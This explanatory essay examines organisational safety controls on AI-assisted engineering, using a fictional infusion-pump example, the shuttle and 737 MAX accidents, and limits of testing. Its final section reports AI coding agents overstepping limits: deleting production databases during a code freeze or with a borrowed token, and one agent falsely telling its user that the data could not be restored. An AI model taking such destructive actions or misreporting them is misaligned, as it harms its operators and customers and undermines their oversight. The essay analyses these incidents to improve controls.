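# Independent validation, process, training and safety culture as safety controls on AI-assisted engineering

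## What is an organisational control, and where does it act in AI-assisted engineering?

In AI-assisted engineering, an AI system produces or changes some of the work, such as program code, a drawing, a set of tests or a safety analysis. AI systems make mistakes, as engineers do, and a mistake in a medical device or an aircraft can injure someone. Companies guard against this partly with technical controls, which are built into the product or the tools, such as an automatic test that blocks a faulty program. They also use organisational controls, which reduce risk through how people and work are organised, including who has to check what, how the checkers are trained, and who may reject the work.

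An automatic test runs whether or not anyone on the team cares about the result. A review by a second engineer protects people only if that engineer reads the change, knows enough to see the fault and feels able to object. Technical and organisational controls overlap, though. A tool can block a change until a second person approves it, but it cannot make that person read the change, and people decide which tests exist.

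### An alarm limit, from request to merge

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein at a steady rate. If the tube kinks or clots, pressure builds behind the blockage, and the pump sounds an alarm once the pressure passes a limit. Suppose a manufacturer has set this limit at 300 millimetres of mercury (mmHg, the unit used for blood pressure). Nurses on adult wards complain that the alarm goes off whenever a patient bends an elbow, and some have begun to ignore it. The product manager decides to raise the limit to 600 mmHg and gives the job to an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with many steps. The agent reads the pump's code, edits it and runs tests. This example is fictitious, but the change follows an ordinary path.

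Some controls act before the agent starts. Access rights, a technical control, let the agent open only the alarm software and prevent it from sending anything to a working pump. The organisational control at this point is a written procedure that requires the product manager to give the reason for the change, list the hazards it could create and name an engineer responsible for the agent's work. A careless request has serious consequences, because the engineers and the agent will write all the later tests to fit it.

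The agent works on a separate copy of the code. It changes the limit, corrects the text on the pump's screen, writes some new tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change to shared code submitted for checking before it is added. Automatic tests start at once and would catch a slip in which the agent raised the limit for one model of pump and left another at 300. They are less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the agent wrote both the code and the new tests. If it misread the request, both probably contain the same misreading. When two checks tend to miss the same fault, they have a shared blind spot, and the second adds less than one would expect.

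The next step is code review, in which a person or system other than the author examines the proposed change. The manufacturer's procedure calls for a human reviewer trained in alarm software and in the usual errors of AI agents. The training includes automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or to overlook what it leaves out. A tidy change with forty passing tests is easy to approve quickly. If the reviewer approves it without writing a comment (a silent approval), the manufacturer has a record that a review took place but cannot tell whether anybody read the code.

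After the approval, the engineer merges the change into the shared code. A software lock prevents the merge until the tests have passed and a second person has approved. The corresponding organisational control is the team's habit of not bypassing the lock, even when a release is late.

### Verification and validation

Every check so far has compared the software with its specification, which requires the pump to sound the alarm within two seconds of the pressure passing 600 mmHg. The new software does this on every pump, so the change passes verification, which is checking that a product meets its specification. Validation is checking that a product does what its users, and those affected by it, need. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a handbook page on independent verification and validation (IV&V), makes the same distinction. Verification looks for evidence that a product conforms to its requirements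 and design, and validation looks for evidence that it "solves the right problem".

On a ward for premature babies, the new limit solves the wrong problem. A premature baby may receive a drug at only 1 millilitre an hour. The tubing and syringe stretch a little under pressure, so the pump keeps pushing fluid into a blocked line for some time before the pressure gets high. Suppose the pressure starts at zero and the tubing and syringe take up 0.1 millilitres for every 100 mmHg. The pump must then push in 0.3 millilitres to reach 300 mmHg and 0.6 millilitres to reach 600, and the wait for the alarm is that volume divided by the flow rate. For an adult on 100 millilitres an hour, the wait grows from about 11 seconds to 22, which hardly matters. For the baby, it grows from 18 minutes to 36, and the baby gets none of the drug during that time. When the blockage clears, the stored 0.6 millilitres,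 more than half an hour's dose, may enter the vein at once.

The specification was wrong for a group of patients, and no one had consulted their nurses. Nobody had made a coding error, so more testing against the same specification would not have exposed the fault.

The same gap exists outside software. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) had an AI system write the program that defines the shape of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing, as one part of a structural analysis with 17 units of work. The program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Tan does not conclude that the spar is safe, because the checks compare the shape with a formal version of the requirement, which can leave out part of what the engineers meant. Some of the calculated stresses also looked favourable, but Tan lacked sufficient evidence that dividing the beam into finer pieces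 would no longer change the answer. Under rules Tan had fixed before the run, those results went to an engineer for judgement and did not count as passes.

A nurse from the neonatal ward could almost certainly have caught the fault in the pump, and perhaps so could an independent assessor whose first question was which patients the manager had in mind. Independence here means that the checker is free from the maker's assumptions, methods, managers and budget. Developers are badly placed to find such a fault. As NASA puts it, "Software development teams cannot be completely objective when reviewing their own work". The same applies to a company's in-house testers, because the product is still partly their own. NASA adds that problems with the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on both. An outside team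 is far smaller than the development team and cannot examine everything, so it has to choose the riskiest parts, and the alarm limits of an infusion pump ought to be near the top of its list.

### Release, and the decision to stop it

Suppose nobody consulted the neonatal ward and the change goes out. The manufacturer uses a staged release, another technical control, in which one hospital gets the new software first while engineers watch the alarm records and keep the old version ready. They can revert the change (undo it after the merge) and then send the earlier software back to the pumps.

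The alarm records look excellent despite the problem. Alarms have fallen by half, as the product manager hoped, and an alarm that comes 18 minutes late looks like any other in the log. A person has to raise the concern, such as a nurse who notices that a baby's line was blocked for half an hour and reports it. Someone at the manufacturer must then be willing to halt the release on the basis of one report, even though the adult wards are delighted and the sales department is waiting. Whether those two people act depends heavily on safety culture, the lasting shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk. Safety climate is a narrower term for what staff currently say about safety in their workplace. Researchers usually measure climate by questionnaire, but the underlying culture is harder to measure.

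The pump's history contains the four organisational controls whose effects are at issue here, and each has its own kind of fault to deal with:

| Control | Fault it should catch or prevent | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation by several parties, such as developers, safety specialists, operators, users and outside assessors (multi-stakeholder validation) | A wrong assumption that the makers all share | One limit suits every patient |
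| Process adherence: people carry out the steps of a procedure in substance, not only on paper | A skipped or empty step | A hazard list that the manager fills in without thinking about low flow rates |
| Training | A fault in plain view that the checker does not recognise | A reviewer who sees "600" and does not know what it does to the delay |
| Safety culture | A fault that someone has noticed and nobody acts on | The nurse's report sits in an inbox |

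The controls depend on one another. A well-trained reviewer with only ten minutes per change will miss much of what they were trained to catch, and a good procedure does little in a company where people are afraid to use it.

### How widely engineers use AI

Software developers have gone furthest in adopting AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools in the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The next round, published in October 2026, drew 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents do so daily, and that 66% of AI users work with coding agents. They mostly generate code in areas they already know (67%) and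 look for bugs (61%). Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, so AI enters mainly early in the path that the pump change followed, before review and release.

Developers' trust in AI output often depends on those later checks. When asked how far they trust AI output, 48% of respondents in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) said they trust it when they can easily verify it, and 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Stack Overflow recruits its volunteer respondents mainly through its own site and mailing list, so these percentages describe its audience better than the profession. Comparisons with earlier years are also rough, because the question about AI use changed in 2026, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out.

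More AI also means more changes to check. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the music-streaming company more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month, and in response altered its testing, its monitoring of running systems and its capacity to roll changes back. A company can expand these technical controls by buying computers, but human review is harder to expand. If the volume of changes doubles and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each change gets half as much review time on average.

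Other branches of engineering are further behind in adopting AI, and the data on them are poorer. Building Design + Construction's *AI paradox* (2026) reported in October that most firms had yet to take AI beyond pilot projects, based on a survey of 750 architecture, engineering and construction professionals in the United States by Bluebeam, which sells software to the construction industry. Ten months earlier, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported on a worldwide Bluebeam survey in which 27% of 1,000 such professionals used AI in their operations.

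The best available figures for product design come from a February 2026 survey of 350 senior engineering leaders, all at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. About 69% said they had adopted AI assistants, Manufacturing Dive reported. Such adoption can be shallow. Industry Today's *How AI is Redefining the Future of Engineering Design* reports that 9% of organisations have a mature AI programme at scale, while 80% are still running pilots and experiments. The survey came from SimScale, which sells simulation software and has an interest in the results.

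Most of the direct evidence on AI-assisted work comes from software, because software teams use AI heavily and keep unusually good records. For a typical change, one can look up who wrote it, who approved it, how long the approval took and whether anyone later reverted it. Bridges have no comparable records, and their faults may take decades to appear. Much of the strongest evidence on organisational controls in general comes from aviation, nuclear power and medicine, but most of it concerns work done without AI, so each application to AI-assisted work needs to be justified.

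### What counts as evidence that a control works

A control works if failures are rarer with it than they would have been without it. Nobody can release the same pump software both with and without an independent assessor, so researchers need a comparison group of similar teams or releases that lacked the control. They also need a measure of failure. A common one in software is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault needing repair or withdrawal.

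The effect of a control is hard to measure because the teams or products that have it often differ from those that don't. If a manufacturer sends independent assessors only to its most dangerous products, those products will still fail more often than the rest, and the assessors will look useless. A rich and careful company tends to have every control at once, so each one looks effective even if it isn't. Assigning the control at random removes both problems, but companies seldom agree to it. Comparing one team before and after a new rule is easier, but in AI-assisted work the model may change during the comparison. A team that tightens its reviews in spring and gets a better AI model in summer cannot tell which of the two reduced its failures.

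Much of the evidence companies offer does not show whether a control reduces faults. A signed procedure, a training certificate or a clean audit shows that a control exists, and a questionnaire in which engineers praise their training shows that they like it, but the fault rate may be unchanged in either case. Tan makes a similar point about human sign-off, which gives a decision its authority but does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct. Tan is also careful not to claim structural safety for the wing-spar workflow. A count of the faults that reviewers find is better evidence because it at least concerns faults, but it does not show how many they missed or how many a later test would have caught anyway.

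A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Tan cites a standard statistical rule that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A pump maker with 100 faultless releases can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%, which is little reassurance for a hospital.

Comparisons between groups need far larger samples. Suppose a serious fault reaches patients in one release out of 1,000, and independent validation halves this rate. A study would need about 47,000 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and no maker of infusion pumps releases software that often. Researchers therefore tend to count more common and milder failures, such as reverts, and assume that whatever reduces these also reduces the rare, serious ones. This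 assumption is reasonable for ordinary coding errors but less safe for a fault like the late alarm, which leads to a revert only if somebody on the ward notices and reports it.

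## Why are an organisation's habits treated as safety controls?

Engineers count habits such as reporting problems and checking one another's work as safety controls for two main reasons. First, investigators of large accidents keep finding faults in the way people worked as well as in the part that broke. Second, where a failure could kill many people, no practical amount of testing can show that failures will be rare enough, so assessors also have to examine how the engineers worked. AI strengthens this argument in some ways but weakens some of the evidence that assessors have relied on.

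### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. On a conference call the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C) because cold rubber seals poorly. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. NASA managers disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour and came back recommending a launch.

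In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had gone against their own engineers "to accommodate a major customer". Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The headquarters office in charge of NASA's safety programme had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At two NASA centres, the safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were checking.

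NASA's flight records contained a warning. Engineers had found O-ring damage in this type of joint on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that there had been little or no trend analysis of the damage. It thought a safety check, in which technicians tested each joint for leaks under pressure, had probably caused much of it. NASA had doubled the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, and the test sometimes blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring.

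In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why experienced engineers kept flying with damaged rings. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but after the first cases the engineers analysed the damage and judged it tolerable. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, so they thought they had fixed the problem. Very unusual damage seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to seem normal for the machine. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. At each step, people compared the latest damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design requirement.

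The Commission blamed the poor flow of information on managers who kept problems to themselves. Vaughan argues that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to analyse it, so the problem reached them together with a reassuring explanation. The two accounts call for different controls. A rule that managers must report problems would help if they had hidden the erosion, but if everyone knew about it and misjudged it, NASA needed safety staff with the money and authority to run their own tests.

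After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters, but safety staff at the centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and struck its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided they didn't need any. The shuttle broke up on its return, and another seven astronauts died. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

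According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident as the External Tank foam". NASA had told the Board in briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the Board found that this was not true in practice.

The similarity between the two inquiries is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it seems. According to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she worked on the Columbia Board's staff and largely wrote the chapter that compares the accidents. But the facts about who paid the safety staff and who could overrule them do not depend on her theory.

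### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new airliner is safe to fly, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system and entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on the reading of a single sensor, although each aircraft had two. When that sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

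Comparing the two sensors would have been an obvious technical safeguard. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined how the aircraft had passed its checks without this safeguard. The Committee blamed faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, pressure to keep production moving, and weak oversight by the FAA. It also found that the project's chief engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The Committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its conclusions about blame deserve more caution than its facts. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations; if so, compliance did not make the aircraft safe.

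Reporting failed at the airline too. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use to regain control. The captain recorded some of the warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know about the remedy.

### The limit of testing

Organisational evidence would matter less if engineers could simply test a product until they knew it was safe. The rule that *n* faultless trials leave a possible failure rate of about 3/*n* also works for hours of operation. Suppose software fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of no failure in *n* hours is then e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ that makes this probability 5%:

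λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Regulators want any failure likely to destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 test rigs running day and night, this would still take 340 years, and any significant change to the software would restart the count. The space shuttle programme had far less evidence. It had made 24 flights without losing a vehicle before the Challenger accident, which ruled out only a loss rate above roughly 12% per flight.

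Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a possible workaround in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, a majority would very rarely be wrong at once. But programmers working separately sometimes make the same mistakes, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as before.

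In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with no strong prior opinion should believe after *n* hours without a failure. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the probability of another *t* hours without a failure is *n*/(*n* + *t*). Software that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another. Anyone who wants to be much more confident needs evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the software. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such knowledge could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

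Standards for critical software require evidence about how the software was developed, as well as about the software itself. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, such as having a test for each requirement. For 30 of them, someone other than the author must check the work.

A mathematical proof avoids this arithmetic because it can cover every possible input at once. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, point out that such proofs need strong assumptions and do not cover interactions between correct components. A proof also takes the specification as given, so it would not have exposed the infusion pump's late alarm.

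The limit matters less for ordinary software. If a company can tolerate one failure in 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours of realistic testing without a failure are enough, and the company needs less evidence of other kinds.

### What AI changes

Documents about a process are useful evidence partly because they take effort to produce. An engineer who writes a thorough hazard analysis must spend days thinking about hazards, and an assessor can treat the document as evidence of that thinking. An AI system can draft a similar document in minutes, possibly without anyone having thought about the hazards. An assessor of AI-assisted work therefore learns less from the document and has to question people, for instance by asking the engineer why one hazard ranks below another.

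Responsibility also changes when an AI agent does the work. A human author can be asked to explain a decision months later, given more training or stripped of a licence, and knowing this gives them a reason to take care. An AI agent has no career to lose, so the organisation has to make a person answer for its work. Kroll and colleagues warn that this arrangement can become a way to shift blame. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, people blame the nurse for not catching it, even if the nurse lacked the time and information to catch it.

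AI also removes some of the clues that reviewers use. A confused engineer often produces untidy code, thin tests or a vague explanation, any of which would make a colleague look more closely. An AI agent can misread a request and still deliver neat code with a fluent summary. Reviewers then have to check the reasoning itself, which takes longer, and they also have more code to check.

Similar concerns apply to the companies that build the AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors examine these companies' safety decisions and internal use of AI as well as their products. They argue that tests of a single model can miss risks that arise from how the company uses and governs it. They also want audit findings to expire when the underlying system changes, which can happen within days. Their reasons are drawn largely from other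 industries, and the proposal does not yet show that such audits reduce harm.

### Layers, control loops and normal accidents

Safety engineers differ on how organisational controls prevent accidents, and so give different advice. The psychologist James Reason described a series of defences, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. Reason attributed the holes to active failures, such as a reviewer missing an error, and latent conditions, such as a staffing plan that leaves every reviewer short of time.

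The Swiss cheese model makes extra layers look very attractive. If an automatic test, a reviewer and a staged release each independently miss one fault in ten, only one fault in 1,000 gets through all three, but one in ten does if they all miss the same faults. Kroll and colleagues criticise the model for treating failures as random. Their criticism applies more to this simple multiplication than to Reason's own account, in which one bad management decision can open holes in several layers.

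Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. In Leveson's view, managers, engineers and software should keep a system within safe limits in much the same way. Each controller needs a safety limit to enforce, the power to act, an accurate picture of the system, and feedback to keep that picture up to date. An accident can happen even when no component has broken, if a controller acts on a wrong picture of the system.

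Leveson's approach describes the pump release better than a row of defences does. The release manager had the power to stop the new software, but the only feedback was the falling number of alarms. Another approval step using the same figures would have changed nothing. On Leveson's approach, the manager lacked a measurement of the time between a blockage and its alarm at each flow rate.

A more basic disagreement is whether organisations can prevent such accidents at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that they are practically inevitable in some systems. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity, as the shuttle's stronger leak test probably did.

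Researchers on high-reliability organisations, many of them based at Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Kroll and colleagues summarise the habits such organisations tend to share: staff treat small irregularities as problems to investigate, managers value maintenance, and inquiries aim to improve the system rather than find a culprit.

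Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory are difficult to test against each other, because Perrow's supporters can say that a safe organisation has been lucky so far, and their opponents can say that any organisation with a bad accident was not truly a high-reliability one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took its description of a good culture from high-reliability research, but it also adopted Perrow's warning that more protective layers are not always better.

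Companies that develop software with AI can partly choose how far Perrow's two conditions apply. Letting agents merge and release changes automatically makes a system more tightly coupled. Releasing to a single hospital and waiting before releasing more widely loosens the coupling, which gives good habits more time to work.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison group

An inquiry works backwards from an accident. Any large organisation has schedule pressure, ignored memos and an underfunded safety office somewhere, so investigators who look for them will find them. They seldom examine similar organisations that had no accident.

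Some of the criticism of NASA, however, came before the loss of Columbia and so was not shaped by hindsight. A review team said in 1999 that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. But not every review was critical. A standing safety panel had found in 1996 that a major outsourcing of shuttle work created no unacceptable risks. And no one knows how many organisations received similar warnings and never had an accident.

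The Board also compared launch failure rates. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit free of schedule and cost pressure, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The gap is large, but the figures come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and commercial rockets may have differed in age and design.

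After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme with strict requirements for keeping water out and a separate organisation to check that they were met. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, and only one since. That was the Scorpion, lost in 1968 after the Navy had cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Better steel and designs must explain part of the improvement, but the change in organisation probably contributed too.

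### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals rank ways to control workplace hazards. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then engineering controls such as machine guards. Administrative controls, which include training, procedures and warning signs, come fourth, ahead only of personal protective equipment such as gloves. Most organisational controls are administrative, so by this ranking companies should use them only when no better option is available.

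The ranking holds when the hazard is known. Once the pump's manufacturer knows about the late alarm, it could supply stiffer tubing or write software that lowers the limit at low flow rates. Either would be more reliable than instructing nurses to inspect every line every ten minutes. For the same reason, a software lock on unreviewed changes is better than a policy that relies on engineers to remember the review.

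But the manufacturer did not know about the hazard, and a list of controls cannot help with a hazard missing from the analysis. Someone had to ask a neonatal nurse, take the answer seriously and pay for the better design. Technical controls also need people to maintain them. NASA cut the mandatory inspections on the shuttle by more than half in the years before Columbia. So the best argument for organisational controls is that they find hazards and maintain the stronger controls, and a company misuses them if it treats them as a cheap substitute for a lock or a redesign.

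### A good process and an unknown failure rate

Even if a team has met every objective in DO-178C, nobody can calculate from this how often its software will fail, and DO-178C warns against inferring a failure rate from its software levels. Process evidence therefore does not fill the gap left by the limits of testing. Critics can also fairly say that a company may go through the steps without reducing any risk.

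The objection is correct, and the best reply is a smaller claim. A record of good work can show that competent people looked for certain faults, used methods that can find them, and were free to report what they found. That makes a serious fault less likely, though nobody knows by how much. Designers should therefore avoid relying on any one program to be almost perfect. They can add a second sensor, or a simple mechanical stop that works even when the software is wrong, so that each part needs only a failure rate that testers can measure. The combined failure rate still depends on the parts not failing together, which engineers have to argue from the design.

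For the pump, an assessor could say that neonatal nurses reviewed the hazard list, that testers measured the alarm delay at a flow rate of 1 millilitre an hour, and that the hospital can return to the old software within a day. Others can check each of these statements, but they cannot check a claim of one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

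## What has gone wrong with AI-assisted changes, and how did organisations respond?

The public record on AI-assisted changes is thinner than the record on the shuttle or the 737 MAX. It consists mainly of company statements, leaked documents and posts by angry customers. In the best-documented cases, an AI agent deleted something on a live system, or an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. Outsiders can usually work out which control failed, but they know much less about whether its replacement works.

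### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, spent nine days building an application with Replit's AI agent. He described what he wanted in plain English and the agent wrote the code, a practice called vibe coding. The agent then deleted the production (live) database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze that Lemkin had declared, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

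The freeze was only an instruction that Replit's system did not enforce. Replit also used a single database for previews, testing and live data, so an agent doing experimental work could erase real records. SaaStr admits it had never imagined this arrangement. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin later said the application was only a demonstration, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, although the data were real and he lost about 100 hours of work.

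Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and a post-mortem (a written analysis of what went wrong), and began separating test and live databases within days, NDTV reported. Replit's documentation now says the agent cannot modify the live database. The agent can still restructure the test database, and Replit copies those structural changes to the live one when the developer publishes a new version. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the developer's approval, so a developer who approves without reading could still lose data.

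### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. The tool was disrupted in mid-December 2025, and GeekWire compared two accounts of what happened.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set-up in which the software ran). The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the result was foreseeable.

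Amazon attributed the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have. It said the event briefly interrupted one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

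These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, since in both an engineer used Kiro with too much access. Amazon's rebuttal did not address whether Kiro had deleted the environment, so the dispute is largely over what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand. But an engineer who knew the system would probably hesitate before deleting it to fix a fault, so permissions that were tolerable for engineers may be too broad for an agent.

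The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. GeekWire added this to its story, and Slashdot's *Was an Amazon Service Taken Down By Its AI Coding Bot?* added Amazon's rebuttal. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never released its internal report on the December event. AWS did publish a timeline, accurate to the minute, after a much larger outage in October 2025.

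Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live system. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that such reviews depend on the employees Amazon has been laying off.

### Amazon's shop, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the longest, customers could not check out for nearly six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (wide effects) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior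 engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The reference to AI was removed from the note before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported, citing CNBC.

Amazon rejected much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but that other outlets kept repeating them. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied the senior sign-off rule.

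A general tightening of procedure is easier to reconcile with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Treadwell wrote that it would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. Engineers would have to get two reviewers, record each change in an approval tool, and pass automated reliability checks. As described, these rules apply whether a person or an AI system wrote the change.

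The same documents suggest that AI was not involved in the worst outage. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant, Q, was one contributor, so this was probably the incident with the outdated wiki. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. According to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, some teams had also skipped or relaxed the two-reviewer step. If so, part of the reset was enforcing a rule that Amazon already had.

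Job cuts may also have contributed to the outages. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and several engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts, so this case is unusually easy to follow.

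The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential did not match. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a digital key, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to PocketOS's account at Railway. The agent used it to delete a storage volume holding the live data with a single command.

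The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its staff rebuilt what they could from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the missing data soon afterwards, and that Crane confirmed this on 27 April.

Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they had deleted it through its website. Deletions requested by a program took effect at once, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs and now delays the deletion of backups too.

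Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could delete.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation on request, and Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether the data still existed. The command that Railway received is better evidence.

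### Which controls failed

| Incident | Control that failed | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Code freeze: present but not enforced. Separate live database: absent | Separate databases, approval of structural changes |
| Cost Explorer | Limits on access: present but misconfigured | Peer review for production access |
| Amazon's shop, 2 March | Internal guidance: present but out of date | Updated guidance |
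| Amazon's shop, 5 March | Formal approval: reportedly bypassed | Two reviewers and compulsory documentation for 90 days |
| PocketOS | Written rules for the agent: present but ineffective. Delay before deletion: absent for requests from programs | 48-hour delay on all deletions |

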